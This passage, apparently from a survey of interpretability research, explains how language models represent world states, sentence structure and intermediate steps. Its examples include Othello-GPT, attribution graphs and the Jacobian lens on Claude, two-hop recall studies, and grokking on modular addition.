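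This also made the edits simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. The model then made 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the represented board, and the model made 0.02 errors per position instead of 2.73.

A small network can represent the board. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a model with four layers and one attention head per layer did so about as well as the original, which has eight layers and eight heads per layer.

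The model probably uses some shortcut alongside its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Many of the remaining empty squares are legal moves by then, so a simpler method may be enough. But when they edited the internal board late in the game, the model made only 0.112 errors per position, which suggests that it was still using the board.

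### How the network computes the board

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found no sign that the network works out the board position by replaying the game move by move, as a person would. It suggests that the network probably combines many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player, presumably because a move to A4 often traps a row of discs. The rule applies regardless of who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes gives the wrong result, which later layers have to correct.

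Other neurons respond to patterns that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns in Othello, and single neurons in three of the later layers identified 75% of them almost perfectly. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps predict legal moves because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules automatically. Short rules about the board described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, the model became much worse at predicting moves that were legal because of that pattern. The effect was about 5 to 10 times weaker for a different pattern at the same square. The affected moves usually kept a good part of their probability, so other parts of the network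 must contribute. Singh and colleagues also cite work that found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't fit such rules.

Several readers who commented on the 2024 report did not think its findings meant that Othello-GPT has no real model of the game. One pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and would look like a collection of unrelated rules if it ran them all at once. Another noted that replaying a game can take 60 successive steps, while the network has only eight layers. The network also can't start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is ready only in a later layer than the one where it would be needed.

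These replies are good because whether a network has a representation is a separate question from how the network computes that representation. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is close to exact by the middle layers, although the rules it uses to compute the board are only roughly right. But the network does not contain a compact version of the rules of Othello.

Representing the current board also falls short of looking ahead to later moves, which researchers have studied in chess networks.

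### An implied map of Manhattan

Othello-GPT suggests that learning to predict a sequence can lead a network to represent the state underlying it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that good predictions are weak evidence that a network has done so. Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all the columns are full. A program that gives every column a probability of 1/7 suggests legal moves in more than 99% of positions, yet it contains no information about the state of the board.

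Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections. Their two tests rely on facts about any map:

- **Compression.** If two routes end at the same intersection, exactly the same onward journeys are possible after both. A model fails if it allows a journey after one route but not after the other.
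- **Distinction.** If two routes end at different intersections, some onward journeys are possible from only one of them. A model fails if it doesn't recognise which.

The transformers did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were possible, they usually found the shortest route, and probes suggested that their activations contained the taxi's current location. They did badly on the new tests. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the models' directions contained flyovers above other streets and streets with impossible orientations. The models also navigated much less reliably when the researchers forced them to take detours.

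One reply is that the training data matters more than the method. When Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT, the one trained on random games passed and the one trained on championship games failed. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so their games provide little evidence about what is legal. Taxi journeys similarly leave out most possible routes through a city.

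The tests also examine only a model's output. A network could represent the taxi's location correctly but have the wrong information about which streets lead away from it. Its map would then be accurate in some places and wrong in others, which fits the finding that its directions work on the kinds of journey in the training data but fail when a detour leads somewhere the data covers less well.

### Orbits without gravity

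In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues examined whether a model can use what it has learned for a new task. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, because he knew that planets move in ellipses, but Isaac Newton's theory of forces was needed to explain why they do and to solve other problems. The researchers examined whether the transformer had learned something like Newton's theory.

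Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its path. A model that already represented the forces, or the masses and distances that determine them, should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers looked for the formula that best described its predictions, they found a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

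They also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Despite its name, it doesn't read activations like an ordinary probe. For Othello, the researchers give every board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled games and look at the labels it gives to other games. They repeat this with many sets of labels and measure two probabilities:

P(same label | same board) and P(different labels | different boards).

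If the model relies on the board, both measures should be high. A model that always answers 0 would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so neither is enough alone. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello models tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal next moves.

This result need not contradict the earlier Othello results, because the experiments test different things. The edits to Othello-GPT showed that information about single discs affects the next move. The inductive bias probe tests what a model relies on when it learns something new. A network could use the board to compute the legal moves, then learn the new labels from those moves rather than from the board. Vafa and colleagues rightly point out that an ordinary probe cannot show whether the model uses the board or the legal moves, because both are readable from its activations.

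The simulated planets are a good counterexample to a strong reading of Sutskever's claim that predicting text very well requires representing the process that produced it. The simulator used Newton's laws to produce the orbits, and the transformer predicted them well without any sign of having learned those laws. Accurate prediction didn't require them, because the planets didn't affect one another and each followed a simple path around its sun. A model can therefore represent the regularities that help with its predictions without representing the deeper ones.

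*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) responds that the reason for the failure is unclear, and investigates the transformer's inductive biases (the kinds of solution its design favours) as a possible cause. If the paper is right, the failure may come more from one way of training a transformer than from prediction in general.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) lists similar internal representations found in chess models and large language models, including linear representations of space and time. It adds that these tasks are too complex for researchers to tell precisely which statistics in the data lead to which representation. The problem is greater for ordinary language, where no simulator can supply the correct internal state for comparison.

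### Concepts shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Some of the active features depended on the language, but others were common to all three prompts, including features for smallness, opposites and largeness. The attribution graphs suggested that the model combined the features for smallness and opposites to activate those for largeness, and that separate features for the language determined which word for "large" it would write.

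They tested this by editing one part at a time:

| Part of the request | Edit | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Replace "opposite" with "synonym" | A word for "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Replace "small" with "hot" | A word for "cold" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Replace the prompt's language with another | A word for "large" in the new language |

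The edit to the operation used the same features in all three languages, although it needed unusually high activations. If the model had stored a separate list of opposites for each language, swapping a shared feature should not have produced suitable answers in all of them. The edits also show that the operation, operand and language are separate enough for researchers to change one without changing the others.

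Claude 3.5 Haiku shares only some of its internal features across languages. When Anthropic compared translations of the same passages, the active features overlapped most in the middle layers and much less near the input and output, where the network has to handle the words of a particular language. The shared features also had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones, so English has a special role even among these features. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The shared features represent common concepts only approximately, and the evidence for them comes from a few carefully studied prompts and a broader measure of overlap.

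### Rhyme sounds in Llama

In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) present evidence that the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 represents the sounds of words, although a model that reads only text could learn which words rhyme from poems or spelling without doing so. They trained a linear probe on the vectors that the model assigns to single-token words before its first layer. The probe identified the sounds in about 96% of words, compared with 42% for a probe trained on random vectors.

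Spelling could explain some of this, because words that end in "-eet" usually sound alike. The researchers therefore changed the vectors. They asked the model for words that rhyme with "leet", subtracted the direction for its vowel and added the direction for the "e" in "bet":

E′ = E + c(μ − ξ),

where E is the original vector, ξ and μ are the directions for the old and new vowels, and c sets the strength of the edit. As c increased, the model tended to switch from rhymes with the old vowel to words with the new one.

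They also used activation patching to find which part of the network passes on information about a word's sound. When they swapped activations between prompts that asked for rhymes with different words, one attention head had by far the largest effect. It attended to the word that needed a rhyme and raised the scores of tokens that sounded similar. Some of these tokens were in other scripts, such as an Arabic letter pronounced "sh" for "plush". This is good evidence that the head passes on more than English spelling, since the Arabic letter does not appear in "plush".

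Other heads can apparently do the same job. When the researchers switched off this head and two similar ones, the model could no longer give a rhyme in a single token. Instead, it built rhymes from pieces, such as "l" followed by "ush", with mixed results. The model behaved normally when any one of the three heads was left on.

Phoneticians chart vowels by the position of the tongue, from front to back and from high to low. In Llama's activations, front vowels were mostly at one end and back vowels at the other, but a few vowels were far from their places on the chart. An approximate match is unsurprising, because the network has to infer sounds from how people use written words.

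These results make it more plausible that a model has the sound of "grab it" available when it writes the second line of the couplet. They do not show that Claude chose "rabbit" early. Llama is a different model, and the edits used single-token words with one vowel, whereas "rabbit" rhymes with a two-word phrase. A model could also look up the sound only when it reaches the rhyme.

### Words and their roles in a sentence

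"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so to tell them apart a network must also represent who does what to whom. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks do this by combining a vector for each word with a vector for its role.

To combine a word with a role, one multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is a grid of numbers called a tensor product. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "cats", (0, 1) for "dogs", (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. Leaving out the verb, adding up the two grids for "cats chase dogs" gives

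| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 | 0 |
| dogs | 0 | 1 |

For "dogs chase cats", the zeros and ones change places. If we simply added the vectors for the two words, we would get (1, 1) for both sentences. The full formula is

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ is the vector for a word, rᵢ the vector for its role, and ⊗ the tensor product. W and b convert the grid into a vector of the right size. They also mix up the numbers, so a person looking at the activations would not see the grid.

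McCoy and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with six tasks that included arithmetic, logic, running short programs and turning sentences into the passive. They chose the roles themselves, such as "adjective describing the object", and fitted the vectors to the model's activations. Then they replaced the model's activations for the task input at every layer with the formula's output. Accuracy stayed close to the original on all six tasks. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. The formula worked best when the activations at each token also included the roles of earlier words.

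This test is demanding because the model had to produce its answer from the substitute. But it doesn't show that the model uses every role in the formula. McCoy and colleagues explain that a formula with more detailed roles than the network needs can fit as well as one with the right roles.

Edits to single parts are more informative. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the combination of "polite" with the role of describing the object and added the combination of "polite" with the role of describing the subject. When they asked the model to put the sentence into the present tense, it behaved as if "polite" had described the economists. Such edits to adjectives worked 98% of the time in this task. The average across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks was 90.3%.

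The researchers could usually change a word by editing the activations only at that word's position. Changing a role worked much less well unless they also edited the activations at other tokens, so the structure of the sentence seems to be spread across several positions.

A network might instead store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes this as implausible for language because the number of combinations would be enormous. McCoy and colleagues tested this possibility by fitting the formula with some combinations left out. If the network stored each combination separately, the formula could not predict the missing ones. It predicted them much better than expected under separate storage for every task except arithmetic, so the evidence for a general scheme is weaker there.

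McCoy and colleagues describe the structure as approximate, partly because the edits sometimes failed and partly because of a test on seven language models. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a model's activations at the final full stop. For sentences with varied grammar, the network reproduced 71% exactly from the activations in a middle layer of GPT-OSS, but 96% from the formula's approximation of them. They take this to mean that the activations are a noisy version of a tidy structure. Some of the noise may be useful, though, since the formula leaves out anything else the model stores at the full stop. Positions in the word order fitted best as roles there, and grammatical roles fitted considerably worse, so a model can represent the same sentence differently at different points.

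Networks often handle new combinations poorly, although an orderly representation should help with them. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. They suggest that a network may learn the scheme only for combinations in its training data. Their own test doesn't rule this out, because they withheld combinations from the formula but not from the language model.

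## Intermediate steps within one forward pass

Othello-GPT computes the state of the board, which is not given in its input tokens, and uses it to predict the next move. Answering an ordinary question can also require an intermediate result. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person first works out that the state is Texas, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer, and then recalls that its capital is Austin.

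An intermediate step is an unstated result that the model computes and that its answer depends on. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might first identify the state as Texas, then use that to answer Austin. But if its training text often mentioned Dallas and Austin together, it may have memorised a shortcut from the question to the answer that doesn't involve representing Texas.

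Researchers call this a two-hop question. The first hop leads from Dallas to Texas, the "bridge entity", and the second leads from Texas to Austin. Composing two facts saves a lot of storage. Suppose a network has to answer the same 20 questions about the home state of each of 1,000 American cities. If it composes facts, it needs 1,000 facts about which state each city is in and 20 about each of the 50 states, or 2,000 in total. If it memorises a shortcut from each city to each answer, it needs 20,000. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, point out that the difference also matters for correcting a model, because editing a stored fact changes the answers composed from it but leaves memorised shortcuts as they were.

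A correct answer fits both explanations, but an experimenter can distinguish them by replacing the model's representation of Texas with that of another state. A model that composes the facts should then name the other state's capital, while a model that uses only a shortcut should still answer "Austin".

### Attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first had to find out where the model represented Texas, if it did so anywhere, and for this they drew an attribution graph:

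1. They train a stand-in for the model, in which sparse features replace the neurons of the MLP layers. A feature in one layer can directly affect any later layer.
2. For the prompt they want to study, they measure how far the stand-in's activations differ from the real ones and add the difference back in as "error nodes". These nodes show how much the features leave out.
3. They copy the attention weights from the real model and hold them fixed.
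4. They compute how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They then prune the features and links that contributed little, and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. They change these groups of features in the real model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Fixing the attention weights makes the fourth stage much easier because the direct contributions then add up. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a link of strength 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to that feature. However, the graph can then show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why attention moved it there.

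In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals in general. Both paths led to features that promote "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed one group at a time in the real model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. The two parts of the question had fairly separate effects, which matched the graph.

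In the main test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for some places that aren't American states also changed the answer accordingly, but this took stronger edits, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt had activated.

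The graph also contained direct positive links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut as well as the two hops. The shortcut wasn't strong enough to keep the answer at "Austin" after the swap. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths like these in almost every prompt they studied. Memorising an answer and working it out can therefore both contribute to the same token, so it is often a mistake to ask which one the model did.

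The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they describe as existence proofs. The Dallas example shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can compose two facts in one forward pass, but it doesn't show how often the model does so.

The stand-in may also reach the same activations as the model through different steps, a problem the researchers call "mechanistic unfaithfulness." Some of the follow-up experiments cannot detect this. When the researchers edit a group of features, they hold activations at the edited values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer match the graph by construction. They therefore put most weight on changes in the real model's output, which the stand-in cannot produce by itself. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is one of these.

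### The Jacobian lens

An attribution graph depends on a second network and on labels that people write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced a method that describes activations in the model's own vocabulary.

An older technique, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the conversion that normally turns the last layer's vector into token scores. It works fairly well near the top of the network. Earlier layers use different directions for the same concepts, so there it often produces gibberish. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by first estimating how a change at the earlier layer usually affects the last one:

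J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The expression being averaged is the Jacobian, a grid of numbers that gives the change in each part of the second vector per small change in each part of the first. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 ordinary prompts. To read an activation, they compute

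lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where norm rescales the vector and W_U is the model's usual conversion into token scores. In words, they multiply the activation by the average effect and convert the result into a ranked list of tokens. The tokens at the top are those that such an activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that depend on one particular context.

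*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma-3-4b, an open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21, and the spider concept was at the top of the list from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

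These lists show what information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Anthropic's researchers also edited the activations, in which each token has its own direction. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", measured how strongly the activation pointed in the directions for "spider" and "ant", and swapped the two values, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

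A repeat of the test used 50 two-hop prompts, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category as the real intermediate. After the swap, the answer matching the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The remaining trials are hard to interpret because the model may have used a shortcut, or the lens may have found only an approximate direction for the concept.

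Another example involved a decision instead of a fact. The prompt described past choices between A and B, ending with A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model then had to answer with one letter, either repeating the last choice or switching. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these representations reversed the model's choice in both cases.

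### Could the swap be changing the answer directly?

Across the test prompts, swaps of the intermediate (such as "spider" for "ant") took effect about 17% earlier at the median than swaps of the answer (such as "8" for "6"). This suggests that the model used the intermediate before it had computed the answer. It also counts against another explanation, in which the experiment would not be evidence of an intermediate step. The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8", since the two often go together, and swapping in "ant" would then add some "6" by accident. In that case, both swaps should take effect in the same layers.

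Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a subtler alternative in the commentary that Anthropic invited from outside experts, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Take the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A network might represent the two names as sums:

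France ≈ Frenchness + country

Paris ≈ Frenchness + capital city

"Champagne" could supply an association with France, and "capital city" could supply one with capital cities. The network would add the two together to get "Paris" without first identifying France. Swapping "France" for "China" would still change the answer to "Beijing", because it would also replace the association with France.

Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude. If both names worked through a shared Frenchness, swapping either one should be about equally effective. But in the layers between the two steps, swapping the intermediate had much more effect than swapping the answer. When he tried to reproduce the result on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. He suspects that his questions were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris that are related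 by simple addition. The same kind of prompt can therefore involve two steps in one model and perhaps a single addition in another.

Anthropic's researchers also tested whether the lens finds the part of a representation that affects the model's answer. They built a second representation of each intermediate without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that hinted at it in different ways. They then split it into a part made of at most 25 lens directions, which typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance, and a much larger remainder. Over 90 two-hop prompts, swapping only the first part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values. The remainder's effect therefore came mostly from later layers writing the concept back into those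 directions.

Several later computations can use the same representation. When the prompts asked for the capital, language or continent of France, the same swap of the "France" representation for the "China" one changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. If the model had relied on a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one swap would not have changed all three answers. Across a wider range of concepts and questions, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed mostly when the lens had detected the original concept only weakly, and it worked particularly badly with number words.

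### A sum computed while copying a sentence

The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers "edly", the token the model was about to write.

This is good evidence that a network can represent more than it needs for the next token. Within the calculation, seven depends on nine, but the copied sentence depends on neither number, so this readout does not show an intermediate step in the full sense.

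A clearer case is Opus 4.5 on "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", where the answer does depend on the earlier results. The lens ranked 21 highest, then 42 several layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the values mattered at those depths. The model therefore computed two intermediate values and then the answer before it wrote anything.

### What the model loses without these representations

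If the lens finds the intermediate results that a model reasons with, removing them should harm reasoning more than it harms ordinary writing. At each position, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions across a band of layers. They left in the directions for tokens that the model was already likely to write next, so that they wouldn't just be deleting the answer.

The unedited Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of the two-hop prompts correctly. Editing the widest band of layers reduced its accuracy to almost zero. The edited model still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. But it dropped well below an unedited Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at decoding Caesar ciphers, completing analogies, summarising, translating and writing sonnets.

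Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things the model can do without these representations. But the edited model also scored below Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, perhaps partly because some trivia questions need more than one step.

Researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the edit changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

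Line breaks, which Claude predicts by tracking line length, gave a similar result. When Claude was only continuing a passage, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping the counts did not change where the line broke. Numbers did appear when Claude was asked how many characters a line contained, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65.

The model must have been using line length in both cases, so a blank readout doesn't mean it computed nothing. The lens finds results in a form the model could put into words, and only for concepts that correspond to a single token. A practised task may use results in some other form.

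### Reproductions on open models

Anthropic released its code, and other researchers have had mixed results with it. Nanda says that he and his colleagues replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, and he is persuaded by the evidence that models store intermediate results. They reproduced the multilingual results well, but some others only weakly. They failed to reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results, which Nanda says may have been because they made mistakes or used a weaker model. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives.

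*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. GPT-2 is small and old, so this is weak evidence about Claude, but it shows that the Jacobian lens isn't reliable for every transformer.

### How often models combine two facts

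The Claude experiments used prompts with a clear intermediate step. Yang and colleagues looked for two-hop recall across a much wider range of prompts in three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. Their 45,595 prompts covered 52 types and included "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

To test the first hop, they compared this prompt with one that named a different song, and checked whether "Superstition" strengthened the internal signal for Stevie Wonder. It did in about 70% of cases. To test the second hop, they edited the activation to strengthen that signal and checked whether the model's predictions moved towards those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions did so in 60% of cases. Both tests succeeded in the same case about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

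If the two results were independent, both tests would still succeed in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases, so the 40% average gives little reason to think that the hops are connected. Better evidence for a connection is that both tests succeeded more than 80% of the time for up to 23% of the prompt types. Yang and colleagues also found that the first hop became more reliable in larger models, while the second hardly improved.

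### Why the order of layers can block the second hop

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, investigated where in the network each hop happens, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They tried to exclude shortcuts by discarding prompts that a model still answered correctly with part of the question removed, for example if it answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is".

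To identify the entity in an activation, the researchers inserted the activation into a separate prompt for a description and read the model's output. Activations from early layers at the word "Imagine" often produced a description of John Lennon. Yoko Ono usually appeared in later layers, at the last word of the original prompt. This is consistent with the network identifying Lennon, passing that information to the end of the prompt and then recalling his spouse.

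The sequence can fail even when the model has learned both facts. A forward pass goes through each layer once, in order, and different layers hold different knowledge. Suppose layers 10 to 15 can recall Lennon's spouse, but the network identifies Lennon only at layer 18. By then, layers 10 to 15 have already run, and the pass can't return to them. If the question had named Lennon, those layers could have used his name to recall his spouse.

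Biran and colleagues tested this by "back-patching". They took an activation from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer in the same position and let the run continue, so that the earlier layers could process it. In up to 66% of the cases a model had got wrong, at least one such patch led to the right answer.

This figure is an upper limit, because it counts a case as fixed if the best choice of layers works. A network with 32 layers offers 496 ways to move an activation from a later layer to an earlier one, and some may succeed by luck. The timing of the first hop is also only moderately good evidence that the models found the bridge entity too late. On average, they first represented it at these layers:

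| Model | Number of layers | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

In two of the six models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong, so its appearing too late can't fully explain those models' errors.

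*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) instead proposes that the early layers recall the relevant knowledge too weakly, and that back-patching strengthens it by inserting a later activation. Back-patching fits both accounts because it gives the early layers a signal that is stronger and available sooner.

Experiments with invented facts support the idea that it matters where a network stores a fact. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and found that they learned to combine facts only when trained long after they had memorised the examples. The trained networks recalled the first fact in lower layers and the second in upper ones. They could combine familiar facts in new pairs, but failed with facts that had never been combined with others in training. Training had not rewarded storing a copy of those facts in the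 upper layers, where the network recalls the second fact.

In a 2024 paper, Balesni, Korbak and Evans found a similar failure in large models, which they named "the two-hop curse". They fine-tuned models on fictional facts. The models could answer two-hop questions about these facts if they wrote out the steps. Without writing out the steps, the models scored no better than chance when the two facts came from separate documents, but they succeeded when both facts appeared together in training or in the prompt. In a later version of the work, models could also combine one fictional fact with one real one, so the failure isn't a general inability to use new facts.

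Real facts give very uneven results. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) excluded questions that a model might answer by association, and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined the facts successfully in 8.4% of cases and GPT-4o in 7.6%. The kind of bridge entity made an enormous difference:

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
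|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

One possible reason is that people often write about a country's capital, language or currency after mentioning something else from that country, so models get a lot of training in using countries as an intermediate step. Years rarely play that role. Texas is much more like a country than like a year in this respect, so the Dallas question is a favourable case.

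Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect score on its 50 two-hop prompts suggests that later models can do more within a single pass. But those prompts weren't a repeat of the shortcut-free test, so the score doesn't show how much models have improved on the kinds of question that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mostly got wrong.

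## Arithmetic as a test of lookup against algorithm

Two-hop questions always leave some doubt about memorised shortcuts, because nobody can list every question answered in a model's training text. Arithmetic is easier to check, because the right answers are easy to work out and the possible sums are easy to count. A model could memorise all 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. For numbers of up to ten digits there are 10²⁰ ways, several million times the number of tokens in Llama 3.1 405B's training text. The method that children learn at school, by contrast, works for numbers of any length.

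Lookup retrieves a stored answer to a particular question. An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that gives the right answer to every question of a certain kind. A heuristic is a rule that gives only a rough answer or narrows down the possible answers, such as "two odd numbers have an even sum". A model could get small sums right in any of these ways.

### From memorising to calculating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130.

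There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. A lookup table of the training sums couldn't reach that accuracy, because even if it treated a + b and b + a as the same sum, it would cover only about 30% of the test sums.

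Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its parameters and activations. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On one of its circles, each number is 14 × 360/113 degrees further round than the one before. For 50 + 80, the steps are:

1. The number 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 80 is at 328.1 degrees. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are (0.34, 0.94) for 50 and (0.85, −0.53) for 80.
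2. It combines them using two trigonometric identities:

   cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.79

   sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = 0.94 × 0.85 + 0.34 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.62

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, the position of 17. The model then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and this point, which gives 17 a score of 1.

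One circle isn't enough, because 25 is only 3.2 degrees from 17 on it and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, on which the numbers go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times, and adds up the scores. If each circle counts equally, the scores are:

| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

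The evidence for this account is unusually complete. When the researchers removed any one of the five circles from the network's output scores, the loss rose significantly. Keeping only the five circles cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output scores had been making the network's predictions worse.

They also tracked how the method developed. For the first 1,400 passes or so, the network memorised the training sums, and removing the five circles did little harm. Over the next 8,000 passes, its answers to those sums depended more and more on the circles, while its loss on the test sums stayed flat. Test performance jumped only after that, as the memorised answers faded. Training included weight decay, which pushes the parameters towards zero and so favours a compact method over stored answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks only memorised.

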